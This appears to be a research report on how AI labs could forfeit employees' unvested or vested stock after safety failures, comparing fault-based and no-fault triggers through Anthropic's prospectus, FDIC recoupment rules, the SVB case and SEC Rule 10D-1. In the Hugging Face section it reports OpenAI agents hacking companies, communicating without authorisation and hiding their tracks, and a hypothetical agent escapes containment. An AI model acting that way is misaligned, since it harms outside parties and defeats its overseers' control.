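# Fault-based and no-fault triggers for forfeiting AI lab employees' deferred pay

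## How AI lab staff are paid in deferred stock and how it can be taken back

Deferred pay is pay that an employer promises now and delivers later. AI laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI defer much of their staff's pay, mostly as stock options and restricted stock units that employees come to own over several years. Until then, and sometimes afterwards, the company can take the stock away under certain conditions. Employers have long set such conditions for people who resign early or commit fraud. They could also set them for safety, so that after an AI system does serious harm, some of the people who built, tested or approved it would lose part of their deferred pay.

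A fault-based trigger takes away an employee's deferred pay only if that person did something wrong, while a no-fault trigger applies whenever a defined event occurs, whoever was to blame. After the same accident, the two triggers can affect quite different people.

### Options, units and vesting

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. If the exercise price is K and the share trades at S, exercising N options makes N × (S − K) before tax, or nothing if S is below K. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, exercised 76,980 options in 2025 and made $385,285, Financial Express reported from the company's prospectus. That is about $5 an option. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise of the share itself with no exercise price, so N units bring N × S. An RSU therefore has value as long as the share does, while an option can easily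 end up worthless.

An award vests when the employee's right to it no longer depends on further service or other conditions. Rao's hiring grant, made in 2024, gave him 14 million options at an exercise price of $1.30 on a common vesting schedule. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years, at roughly 292,000 a month. By the end of 2025 he had served twenty of the forty-eight months, so 5,833,330 options had vested (including the few he had exercised) and 8,166,670 had not. An employee who resigns before an award has fully vested normally keeps the vested part and loses the rest.

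Vesting can depend on more than length of service. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units (RSUs) require both four years of service and an effective registration statement for the company's initial public offering (IPO), according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. A registration statement is the disclosure document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Until Anthropic's took effect, these units could not vest, however long their holders had worked there.

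### Malus, clawback and the trigger

Malus means reducing or cancelling deferred pay before it vests or before the employee receives it. Clawback means recovering pay that has already vested or that the employee already has. For example, a company applies malus if in 2027 it cancels an engineer's stock units that were due to vest in 2028. It applies clawback if it demands the proceeds of shares she sold in 2025. Forfeiture is the general term for losing deferred pay in either way.

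Malus is easier to apply than clawback because the company still holds the pay and can withhold it. Under clawback, the company has to collect from someone who may have sold the shares, paid tax on them and spent the rest. Employees also tend to regard vested stock as already theirs, which is partly why OpenAI's 2024 dispute over departing employees' vested equity was so bitter.

A trigger is the condition that must be met before pay can be forfeited. A fault-based trigger requires misconduct, recklessness or negligence by the person who loses the pay. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, and negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person in that role would have taken. For example, an engineer loses her unvested units if an investigation finds that she switched off a safety control on purpose.

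Under a no-fault trigger, employees forfeit pay if a defined event happens, regardless of what they did or knew. For example, everyone on a model's release team might lose a fifth of the year's stock units if the model does more than $100 million of damage to outsiders. The equivalent in tort law, which covers civil wrongs, is strict liability. A tiger's keeper is liable if it mauls someone, even if the cage was well built.

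A fault-based trigger applies to the people at fault. A no-fault trigger doesn't identify anyone, so it needs a second clause to specify who can lose pay (the team, the executives or the whole company) and how much. Two companies could therefore adopt the same no-fault event and have very different policies.

### What Anthropic's employees hold

Anthropic's figures became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC. At 30 June its outstanding options had an aggregate intrinsic value of $98.205 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. This is S − K from the formula above, summed over all the options. The average exercise price was only $2.89, so nearly all of each share's value counted toward the total. Options worth $50.077 billion had vested and were exercisable,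 which leaves about $48.1 billion unvested.

Anthropic had 5,300 staff on 30 September, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. Dividing the total value of unvested options by the September headcount gives roughly $9 million per employee. This average is crude because the two figures are dated three months apart and early employees presumably hold far more than people who joined this summer. IBTimes UK noted that the filing does not show who holds what.

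The unvested units are harder to value. Anthropic reported $23.7 billion of unrecognised RSU expense, which it expects to recognise over about 2.1 years on average. This accounting cost is based on what the units were worth when the company granted them, and Anthropic's shares have risen a great deal since. In June 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received 1,717,000 units that Anthropic valued at $9.26 million, or about $5.39 each. The company valued its shares at $17.66 at the end of that year and sold them to the public at $83 less than eleven months later. The unvested units are therefore very likely worth well above their book cost, but the roughly fifteenfold rise since June 2025 does not apply to the whole $23.7 billion, because Anthropic recorded later grants at higher prices.

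Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the offer price as $83, a valuation of about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

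The listing reduced the amount of stock subject to malus. The prospectus bars any sale before the registration statement takes effect, so the IPO condition on the RSUs no longer prevents them from vesting. Units whose holders had already completed the required service could vest at once, and the company can now recover those units only through clawback. Anthropic had estimated the accounting cost of the service already completed at $2.9 billion, assuming the offering closed on 30 June. The large majority of the RSU cost relates to future service, and malus remains available for that portion.

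Most employees cannot yet sell what has vested. The Tech Portal reported a lock-up, a temporary ban on sales, of up to 180 days for most existing holders, though employees other than the founders may sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. IBTimes UK reported that eligible holders may transfer a further 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. Vested shares belong to the employee during the lock-up, and the ban by itself gives the company no right to take them. But it makes a clawback easier to collect while it lasts, because the employee still holds the shares. This does not apply to the cash from Anthropic's tender offer in April, when the company bought back about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion and current and former employees were among the sellers.

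### What Anthropic can already take back

According to Financial Express, Anthropic has a clawback policy that allows it to recover compensation after a financial restatement (a correction to accounts it has already published). Rule 10D-1, which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, requires US-listed companies to have such a policy. This does little for safety, because an AI agent that escapes and harms outsiders does not make last year's accounts wrong.

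The ordinary terms of employment have more force. Vesting depends on continued service, so an employee who is dismissed normally loses any stock that has not vested. Dismissal therefore works much like malus, the cancellation of deferred pay before it vests.

Anthropic has softened this effect for its most senior people. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (the company's president) and Rao signed severance agreements in October 2026. Any of the three who is dismissed without "cause" or resigns for good reason becomes eligible for twelve more months of vesting on time-based awards, as well as salary and health cover. On Rao's 2024 grant alone, that would be 3.5 million options, which at the $83 offer price would be worth about $286 million more than their exercise price.

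The default for these executives is therefore the opposite of a no-fault trigger. If a board lost confidence in an executive's judgment after a safety failure and removed them without being able to show "cause", the executive would leave with more stock than if they had quit.

Much then depends on how the contract defines "cause". A definition limited to wilful misconduct would protect a merely careless executive, but one that included gross negligence might not. Press coverage of the filing gives neither the definition nor the forfeiture terms for ordinary staff. Both are most likely in the equity plans and severance agreements, which *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) counts among the filing's 33 exhibits.

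Rijo found one forfeiture term that requires no finding of fault. Anthropic is creating a class of voting stock for employees, and a holder who goes to work for a competitor loses it. Changing jobs is not misconduct, so it counts as a defined event in the sense above. But the stock carries only votes on a narrow set of matters and no economic rights, so an employee who forfeits it loses no money.

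The evidence gathered here is only about Anthropic, so it does not show what the industry as a whole does. The research did not cover the award terms at OpenAI, Google or Meta. It also did not cover whether any lab has published a trigger for safety failures or cut someone's pay after an incident, so the lack of an example here is not evidence that none exists.

### The Hugging Face incident

The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over long periods, hacked the software company Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that over the summer the agents broke into several companies, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging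 Face hack. It later dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped to investigate the hack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information; they called this a pretext and said the company was punishing them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. KJZZ reported nothing about their stock, but the dispute shows how hard it may be to apply a fault-based trigger when the employer also decides who is at fault. Two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged boards across the industry to set "clear consequences for unauthorized overrides" of safeguards, and loss of pay is an obvious candidate.

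### One accident, five employees

An invented case makes the two triggers easier to compare. A lab is testing an AI agent in a closed environment. The agent escapes and does $500 million of damage to outsiders. Five employees each hold $2 million of unvested stock (at Anthropic's offer price, about 24,100 units apiece):

- A knowingly disabled a network block in order to meet a deadline.
- B misconfigured the same block through carelessness.
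- C worked on the same team and had warned in writing that the environment was not secure.
- D, a vice-president, approved the test run on the information then available.
- E works on an unrelated product.

The example assumes that an investigation has established all of this, although real investigations often end with several people blaming each other. It also assumes that the $2 million is the value on the day the lab decides what to do. The lab's share price would probably have fallen by then, so all five, including E, would have lost money even without a trigger. The example ignores that loss and covers only the stock that remains. Since none of it has vested, the lab needs only malus, which cancels unvested stock.

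Even if all five forfeited everything, the lab would keep only $10 million, enough to cover 2% of the harm. Insurance may not cover the rest, at least for the worst accidents. Anthropic warned in its filing that it might be unable to insure against a catastrophic AI incident, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If taking the stock is justified, it is because the prospect of losing it changes how people behave beforehand, or because someone deserves to lose it.

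Under a fault-based trigger, A forfeits $2 million. B does too if the trigger covers negligence, but forfeits nothing if it requires at least recklessness. C and E forfeit nothing. D probably forfeits nothing either, unless a reasonable vice-president would have asked for more information before approving the run, which would make D negligent too.

The damage plainly meets a no-fault trigger of, say, $100 million in harm to outsiders, so nobody needs to ask who did what. Who forfeits depends on the second clause. If it covers the whole company, all five forfeit, including C, who gave the warning, and E, who had never heard of the test. If it covers the team, A, B and C lose the same amount. If it covers only vice-presidents and above, only D forfeits, and A, who switched off the block, keeps the full $2 million unless the lab also has a fault-based trigger.

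## Triggers that require misconduct or negligence

Employee A disabled the network block on purpose, B carelessly misconfigured it, and D approved the test. Under a fault-based trigger, one, two or all three of them could lose stock, depending on how much fault the trigger requires. The lab also has to decide what an investigation must prove about each person's knowledge, the care their role required and their part in causing the harm.

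### Degrees of fault

Dishonesty, the most serious degree, means deceiving someone on purpose. The lab must prove that the employee knew a statement was false, or knowingly hid something, and meant others to rely on it. The standard of care is irrelevant. Nothing in the example shows that A was dishonest, but A would have been dishonest if A had told a colleague that the block was still on.

To prove a deliberate breach, the lab must show that a rule existed and that the employee knew about it and chose to break it. The lab doesn't have to show that the employee wanted or expected harm. That description fits A if the lab had forbidden staff to disable the block without permission. If there was no such rule, the lab would have to prove recklessness.

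To show recklessness, the lab must prove that the employee knew of the danger. If A read C's written warning before disabling the block, A can hardly claim ignorance. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on culpability for AI systems, notes that US product-liability law has long accepted a company's internal safety reports as evidence of what it knew or could foresee.

An engineer can be negligent without being aware of the risk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI developers, as experts, are likely to face a different standard of care from everyday users. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care, and courts differ on how close it comes to recklessness.

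Failure to supervise is negligence by someone responsible for other people's work. The lab must show that oversight was part of the manager's job, that a reasonable manager would have done more, and that doing more would have prevented the harm. A subordinate's misconduct is not enough, because the manager may have supervised perfectly well. (British banking rules allow some cuts to managers' pay without any finding of personal fault.)

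Causation can be hard to prove. But-for causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the person's act or omission. A switched off a block that B had misconfigured. If B's mistake alone would have let the agent out, A can argue that the agent would have escaped anyway. B can argue the same, because A had switched the block off. Under a strict but-for test, both might keep their $2 million. A trigger can avoid this result by covering harm that a person caused "alone or together with others".

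The law sometimes also requires proximate causation, a close enough link between the act and the harm, which usually means that the harm was foreseeable. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a bank executive who approved a transaction without the required financial analyses or personal guarantees and gave false information. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits, imposed sanctions in 2020. In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the appeals court should have sent the case back to the agency, because the FDIC had not applied proximate causation to the effects of the misconduct. In June 2026 Orrick reported that the FDIC had reaffirmed its findings and imposed the same sanctions.

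A lab could avoid such disputes by dropping the causation requirement for dishonesty and deliberate breaches. An employee who lied about a safety control would then lose pay even if no harm followed. This would also deter employees who expect their misconduct to cause no harm.

### The FDIC's power to recover executives' pay

Section 210(s) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, contains a fault-based trigger. It applies when the government puts a failing financial company through "orderly liquidation", a special alternative to bankruptcy for companies whose collapse would endanger the financial system. The FDIC, as receiver, takes over the company and settles its debts.

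Section 210(s) of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the FDIC, as receiver, recover pay from any current or former senior executive or director who was "substantially responsible" for the company's failed condition. It can recover whatever the person received in the previous two years, or over any period in cases of fraud, including salary, severance, deferred pay and profits from selling the company's shares. The FDIC must weigh the financial and deterrent benefits of recovery against its cost, so it has little reason to pursue small sums.

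The FDIC's rule defines "substantially responsible". Its text, in the eCFR's *Recoupment of compensation from senior executives and directors*, has two parts:

- The person failed to show the skill and care of "an ordinarily prudent person in a like position" in similar circumstances.
- As a result, the person "individually or collectively" caused the company a loss that materially contributed to its failure.

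The words "individually or collectively" address the problem that A and B create, since an executive cannot avoid forfeiture just by showing that colleagues were careless too.

The FDIC's *Certain Orderly Liquidation Authority Provisions* (2011) confirmed that ordinary negligence is enough. One commenter had wanted a no-fault trigger, with responsibility following from the company's failure alone. The FDIC kept the conduct test because it read the Act as aimed at executives and directors who had not performed their duties.

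The same Act requires more fault before regulators can ban someone from the industry. Under the U.S. Code's *Ban on certain activities by senior executives and directors*, the person must have shown "personal dishonesty" or a "willful or continuing disregard" for the company's safety or soundness. The person must also have gained from the misconduct, and the misconduct must have contributed to the failure. Congress apparently regarded a ban of at least two years as a heavier penalty than the loss of two years' pay. Forfeiture may not be the lighter penalty at Anthropic, where unvested options average roughly $9 million per employee.

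A lab could not copy the FDIC's test unchanged. The test would not cover A and B, who are not senior executives, and D's forfeiture would depend on whether D had caused the lab a loss, even though most of the damage fell on outsiders.

### Who has to prove fault

In a civil case, the side making a claim normally has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true. The FDIC's rule makes an exception by presuming that some people are substantially responsible for the company's failure. They include the chair, chief executive, president and chief financial officer, and anyone in a similar role who was responsible for strategy, policy or company-wide operations. The presumption also covers people whom a court has found liable for disloyalty to the company, and those who lost their posts under another section of the Act.

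Holders of the named offices can rebut the presumption with evidence that they took ordinary care. The others must produce evidence that they did not cause a loss that materially contributed to the failure. Read literally, the rule does not let a careless chief executive rebut the presumption by showing that the carelessness made no difference, though a court might allow it.

Suppose a lab adopted such a presumption and applied it to D. Nobody kept minutes of the meeting at which D approved the test, and the remaining evidence is evenly balanced. D keeps the $2 million if the lab has to prove negligence, but loses it if D has to prove reasonable care. The burden of proof can decide a case in which records are missing, though it makes no difference when the evidence clearly favours one side. The presumption therefore gives managers a good reason to document their decisions. It could be unfair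 to a manager who has left and can no longer see the lab's files, so the lab should guarantee former managers access to those files.

Some presumptions are weaker than this and only require the accused person to produce some evidence, after which the claimant must prove the case as usual. The FDIC's wording ("may be rebutted by evidence") could support either reading, but the FDIC said executives would have the burden of proving that they had exercised business judgment, which suggests the stronger version.

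Some commenters objected that a presumption based only on someone's position would discourage people from taking the job. The FDIC kept the presumption but exempted executives who join in the company's last two years to help rescue it. The FDIC can still pursue these executives if it proves its case without the presumption. One commenter thought the exemption was too narrow. A lab might want a similar exemption for a security chief who joins after a first accident.

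*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes giving AI developers who join a private oversight scheme some protection from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. In one version, courts would presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured party showed otherwise. A lab could then benefit from this presumption in court even if it presumed its own executives were at fault when deciding whether they forfeit deferred pay.

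The FDIC expects to recover pay through the courts because executives already have the money. By contrast, a lab that applies malus withholds the stock, and the employee has to sue to get it. This puts the cost and delay of a lawsuit on the employee, even if the contract requires the lab to prove fault, and makes it easier for a lab to act on a pretext.

### What proving negligence took at Silicon Valley Bank

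When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the government did not use orderly liquidation, as an opinion piece in The Hill complained, so Section 210(s) did not apply. In an ordinary bank failure, the FDIC can sue for gross negligence or any lower degree of fault that state law allows, according to American Banker's *Inside the growing bipartisan demand for CEO accountability*. Thirteen US senators from both parties have introduced the *Failed Bank Executives Clawback Act* to clarify that the FDIC and other regulators can also claw back executives' pay in such failures.

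The FDIC sued 17 former SVB executives and directors in January 2025, alleging gross negligence (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC sues former SVB execs over bank closure*, 2025). That October, a judge ruled that they must face the suit (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure*, 2025). The suit was still pending in August 2026, when the FDIC won a related case against the bank's former parent company (PYMNTS, *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC*).

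The parent had sued the FDIC, alleging that it had blocked access to about $1.93 billion of the parent's deposits at the bank. The two sides later set the claim at $1.71 billion. The FDIC argued that it could keep the money because officers serving both companies had mismanaged the bank. In February 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order Granting FDIC's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that an ordinary negligence standard applied to those officers. She held that California's business-judgment rule, which stops courts from second-guessing good-faith decisions in hindsight, protects only directors. The parent had argued that California would follow Delaware, where it claimed courts had recently extended similar protection to officers. Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so a lab that writes "negligence"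 into its award terms should state whether executives like D get this protection.

According to ArentFox Schiff, the FDIC's law firm, Freeman found after a three-week trial that the officers had mismanaged the bank's interest-rate and liquidity risk, improperly ended its hedges and approved a $294 million dividend shortly before it failed. Stempel (2026) reported in *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* that her decision ran to 206 pages. Legge, a legal analyst at Octus, noted that the decision lets the FDIC keep the whole sum unless an appeal succeeds.

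The FDIC's first win was over money it already held, as a lab applying malus would. Even so, almost three and a half years passed between the collapse and the judgment. Most of a four-year stock award would vest in that time, so a lab with a fault-based trigger needs the power to suspend vesting during an investigation. An internal inquiry should be much faster than a trial, though an employee could still challenge its findings in court.

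### What counts as reasonable care at an AI lab

An investigator cannot find negligence without a benchmark of reasonable care. Bridge engineers have decades of established practice to draw on, but AI labs have tested autonomous agents for only a few years, and testing and containment methods change within months. A test environment that looked normal in June 2026 might have looked careless in August, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Since stock vests over several years, investigators may apply newer standards to old decisions unless the trigger requires them to judge by what people knew and did at the time.

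The lab's own written safety framework is the easiest benchmark to apply because employees can read it in advance and investigators can check their conduct against the version in force at the time. The SVB trial shows that a company's own limits can be useful evidence. *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the bank's former chief financial officer acknowledged that, months before its collapse, the bank had taken sustained "excessive risks" under its own definition.

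The lab writes the framework, so its executives can protect themselves by loosening the text. A cautious lab that writes strict rules exposes its staff to more forfeitures than it would with vague ones. A framework may also cover broad questions, such as when to halt development of a dangerous model, but give no instructions for checking a network block.

Industry custom is harder for one lab to manipulate. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points to emerging standards for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), risk analysis and outside audits. But a handful of labs do most frontier work and keep many of their security practices secret, so an engineer may be unable to learn what is customary elsewhere.

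A whole industry can also be careless. In a 1932 case about tugboats, a US court expected operators to have radio receivers for weather warnings even though carrying them was not yet customary. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies this precedent to AI. A framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends a plan for halting the development and deployment of unacceptably risky systems. According to a 2024 assessment cited in the paper, many frontier labs did not appear to have followed this recommendation. A court might judge a lab by the written standard rather than by common practice. That seems reasonable for a company, but it is harsh on a junior engineer who followed common practice in the field.

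An expert could instead decide afterwards what a reasonable employee would have done. This works even when no rule or custom exists, but the expert already knows the outcome. SVB's former parent argued at trial that regulators were using hindsight to attack decisions that had been reasonable at the time (Sanneh, 2026, *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*). The parent lost, but hindsight can still distort an expert's judgment of what was reasonable.

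A finding of negligence can depend heavily on the expert's estimate of risk. Some scholars call conduct negligent if the probability of harm multiplied by its size is greater than the cost of preventing it, a test that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes is debated. Suppose that checking the network block would have taken B ten minutes and cost the lab $100. With $500 million at stake, skipping the check was negligent under this test if the chance that it would have prevented an escape was above one in five million. Nobody could have measured that chance beforehand, and hardly anyone would estimate it to be lower than that after an escape.

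A lab could reduce hindsight bias by giving the expert only documents from before the accident. It could also mix them with records of tests that went well, without revealing which test failed. Finding an independent expert would still be hard, because many of the people with the relevant knowledge work for the lab or its competitors.

For engineers, the lab's written rules are probably the best of these benchmarks, provided that they cover everyday tasks and that engineers are judged by the version in force when they acted. Industry custom and outside experts are better benchmarks for executives, who have more control over the lab's rules.

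### Which of the five employees lose their stock

The table applies each degree to the example, assuming that a trigger also covers every graver degree and that joint causation is enough.

| Least fault that triggers forfeiture | A | B | D | C and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | Loses only if A deceived someone | Keeps | Keeps | Keep |
| Deliberate breach of a rule | Loses if a rule protected the block | Keeps | Keeps | Keep |
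| Recklessness | Loses if A knew the danger | Keeps | Loses only if D knowingly took a serious, unjustified risk | Keep |
| Negligence | Loses | Depends on the benchmark | Depends on D's own decision to approve | Keep |
| Failure to supervise | Loses | Depends on the benchmark | Depends on D's duty to supervise | Keep |

Suppose that B entered a wrong setting and didn't test the block afterwards. That is careless in the everyday sense, but whether it counts as negligence depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark is the lab's own framework, which only calls for "appropriate isolation", B may keep the stock because no written rule required a test. If the benchmark is the practice at comparable labs, and engineers there always run a test, B probably loses $2 million. An expert who knows that the agent escaped is likely to find B negligent even if such tests were rare at the time.

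D's case depends mainly on what a vice-president had to supervise. If C's warning reached D, a reasonable vice-president would probably have asked about it before approving the run. Approving the run anyway could even be reckless if D understood the danger. If the warning stopped with a team leader, D's fault depends on whether D should have made sure that such warnings reached the person approving the test. A vice-president in charge of testing probably had that duty, while one who only approved the budget probably did not.

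A trigger limited to recklessness would give D a reason to avoid hearing bad news, because D cannot knowingly ignore a warning D never received. If the trigger also covers failure to supervise, D gains much less by avoiding bad news, but it is still unclear how much checking is enough. Suppose a two-week delay for further review would have cost the lab $5 million. Under the formula, the delay was worthwhile only if it would have reduced the chance of the accident by at least one percentage point. D could reasonably have believed that the reduction would be smaller.

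C keeps the stock whichever degree of fault the trigger requires. A written warning is good evidence of reasonable care, unless C also had the job of stopping unsafe tests. E also keeps the stock under any benchmark or presumption about supervision, because E had no duty towards the test and did nothing to cause the escape.

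## The Dodd-Frank rule: recovery of pay without fault

C and E keep their stock under every fault-based trigger because they did nothing wrong. US securities law is harsher on company executives, who can lose pay when their company has to correct published accounts, even if they neither made the error nor knew about it. Congress created this liability in laws passed in 2002 and 2010. The 2010 law is an obvious but imperfect precedent for a lab that wants a no-fault trigger for safety failures.

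### Misconduct by the company under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 304 of the Act applies when a company restates its accounts because of misconduct, but it does not specify whose misconduct counts. The chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus and any incentive-based or equity-based pay they received in the twelve months after the company first published the faulty accounts. They must also hand over their profits from selling the company's shares in that period.

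That question came to court in the case of Maynard Jenkins, who ran the car-parts retailer CSK Auto while it was committing accounting fraud. Four other executives faced civil and criminal charges. The SEC did not accuse Jenkins of taking part, but in July 2009 it sued to recover his bonuses and stock profits, calling him "captain of the ship". This was the first time it had used section 304 against someone it did not accuse of any other violation.

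In June 2010 a federal court in Arizona rejected Jenkins's argument that a chief executive had to commit misconduct personally before owing anything. It held that "the misconduct of the issuer", meaning the company, "is the misconduct that triggers the reimbursement obligation", National Law Review reported. The court noted that executives can profit from misconduct they know nothing about. The Act's history gave this reading some support, because the Senate had tabled an amendment that would have limited section 304 to officers and directors who knew of the company's violation, according to another National Law Review article. That is only suggestive, since senators set amendments aside for many reasons.

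Jenkins agreed to return $2.8 million, according to the SEC's *Former CEO to Return $2.8 Million in Bonuses and Stock Profits Received* (2011). The agency had sought $4 million, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Another SEC Clawback Settlement* (2011) suggested the lower figure might send mixed signals about such cases. In 2016 a federal appeals court read section 304 the same way in *SEC v. Jensen*, a case against the former chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water, a water-treatment company.

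Section 304 requires proof of misconduct at the company, but not of fault by the executive who repays. The repayment can also be much larger than the executive's gain from the false accounts. If a chief executive received a $1.0 million bonus but would have received $0.7 million on correct accounts, section 304 requires repayment of the whole $1.0 million.

### What triggers Rule 10D-1

Section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act dropped the misconduct requirement in 2010. It also extended recovery to executive officers generally and limited the amount recovered to the excess pay. Congress left the details to the SEC, which adopted Rule 10D-1 in October 2022 by a vote of three to two, as WorldatWork's *SEC Adopts Executive Compensation Clawback Rules* reported.

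The rule requires stock exchanges to refuse to list any company that does not have a recovery policy and comply with it. Companies on Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange had to adopt their policies by 1 December 2023, according to Trotter's *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful?* (2025). The company itself recovers the pay, and its board has little discretion over whether to do so.

The trigger is an accounting restatement that the company must prepare because of a material error, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) covers two kinds of restatement. A "Big R" restatement corrects accounts that were materially wrong when the company published them. A "little r" restatement corrects smaller errors that have built up over time.

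Suppose a company overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years, and no single year's error is material. Correcting the whole $100 in the fifth year would make that year's results materially wrong, because $80 of it belongs to earlier years. The company therefore has to revise the earlier accounts, which is a "little r" restatement. A stock split or a switch between two acceptable accounting methods also changes old figures, but doesn't trigger recovery because it doesn't correct an error.

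Recovery covers pay from the three completed financial years before the trigger date. The trigger date is when the board concludes, or reasonably should have concluded, that the company must restate its accounts. If a court or regulator orders a restatement earlier, the order's date applies. For example, if a company whose financial year is the calendar year concludes in November 2024 that it must restate its accounts, and publishes the corrected accounts in January 2025, recovery covers 2021, 2022 and 2023.

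The words "reasonably should have concluded" apply only to the timing of the company's decision, so an officer's own carelessness is irrelevant, even though the wording resembles a negligence test. Without those words, a board could delay its decision until a lucrative year had dropped out of the three-year period.

Under Rule 10D-1, an officer "receives" pay in the year the target is met, even if the company delivers it later. In the SEC's example, an officer earns stock units on results for 2020 to 2022 but must stay at the company until the end of 2024 to get them. If the board decides in 2023 that the accounts were wrong, the company reduces the number of units it will deliver. This reduction is malus, although people usually call the rule a clawback rule.

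### Which people and which pay it covers

The rule covers the company's president, its principal financial and accounting officers, vice-presidents in charge of a principal business unit, division or function, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. Former officers remain liable for pay from their time in office. The rule would not cover A, B, C or E unless they held such a post. It would cover D only if D ran a major part of the lab or made policy for it, and approving one test run would not count as either.

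The pay must depend at least partly on a financial measure, such as revenue, profit or the share price. Applied to the kinds of pay a lab might offer its executives, the SEC's definition gives these results:

| Pay | Does Rule 10D-1 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Bonus for reaching a revenue target | Yes |
| Stock units that vest if profit reaches a target | Yes |
| Stock units that vest if the share price reaches a target | Yes, using an estimate |
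| Ordinary salary | No |
| Bonus for finishing a project | No |
| Bonus for passing a safety evaluation | No |
| Stock that vests after four years' service | No |

Most of the stock at Anthropic therefore seems to fall outside the rule, since neither continued service nor a stock-market listing is a financial measure. The rule also exempts pay that an executive received before the company listed its shares. But it covers an award granted before the listing if the executive meets the award's financial target afterward.

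Some commenters wanted the SEC's rule to cover stock that vests through service alone. One warned that excluding this stock would encourage companies to grant more of it and tie less pay to performance. The SEC kept the exclusion but treated share-price targets as financial measures, partly because companies might otherwise have switched to such targets to avoid recovery.

### A $1.0 million bonus on corrected accounts

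The company first recalculates the financial measure from the corrected accounts, then recalculates the pay that depends on it. It recovers the difference:

Amount recovered = pay received − pay due on the corrected accounts

If the second figure is as large as the first or larger, the company recovers nothing.

Suppose the head of research at a listed lab receives a bonus of $1,000 for every $1 million of annual revenue above $4 billion. The lab reports revenue of $5 billion, so the bonus is $1 million. The finance department later discovers that it recorded $300 million of subscriptions a year too early. Revenue was actually $4.7 billion, so the bonus should have been $0.7 million. The lab must recover the $0.3 million difference, even though the head of research had nothing to do with the accounts and could not have spotted the mistake.

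The result depends heavily on the bonus formula. If the lab had promised $1.0 million for reaching $5.0 billion in revenue and nothing for falling short, the head of research would have to repay all of it. The same would be true if correct revenue had been $4.999 billion, provided the error was material. Even an error of $1 million in $5 billion could be material, because under SEC staff guidance companies should consider whether a mistake increased management's pay.

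If the board had used its discretion to reduce the original bonus, the company compares the corrected figure with what it paid. In the SEC's example, the formula originally gave $3,000, but the board paid $2,000. After the correction, the formula gives $1,800, so the company recovers $200.

The calculation ignores tax, which can leave an innocent officer worse off than if the accounts had been right from the start. Suppose the head of research paid 40% tax on the $1.0 million, kept $600,000, and then repaid $300,000, leaving $300,000. With correct accounts, the bonus would have been $700,000, or $420,000 after tax. The head of research is $120,000 short unless the tax authorities give relief for the repayment. Several commenters asked the SEC to base repayment on after-tax pay for this reason, and two thought that pre-tax recovery could be punitive, but the SEC kept the pre-tax calculation.

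Pay tied to share price is harder to recalculate, because a company can't work out from a corrected balance sheet what the price would have been. It has to estimate, and other news may have moved the price at the same time. The rule allows a reasonable estimate, but the company must document its method and send that record to the exchange.

### Few exceptions and no reimbursement

A company can give up recovery only if its independent directors decide that it is impracticable, and Rule 10D-1 limits the grounds:

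- The company has made a reasonable attempt to recover the pay, and paying outsiders to enforce the policy would cost more than the sum at stake.
- Recovery would break a law of the company's home country that was in place before 28 November 2022.
- Recovery would probably cost a broad-based retirement plan its tax-qualified status.

The rule makes no exception for innocence, financial hardship, long service or a conflict with a US state's wage law. The head of research would have to repay the $0.3 million even after spending it.

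The company also may not indemnify officers for what they repay or pay the premiums on insurance against the loss. Jenkins had argued against the SEC's reading of section 304 that Delaware law would let CSK Auto reimburse him if he had acted in good faith, so it would be absurd to make an innocent executive repay the company. Rule 10D-1's ban stops the company from returning the money. A lab that wrote its own no-fault trigger would need a similar ban, since otherwise the board could cancel an executive's stock one month and replace it with a new grant the next.

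### The SEC's reasons

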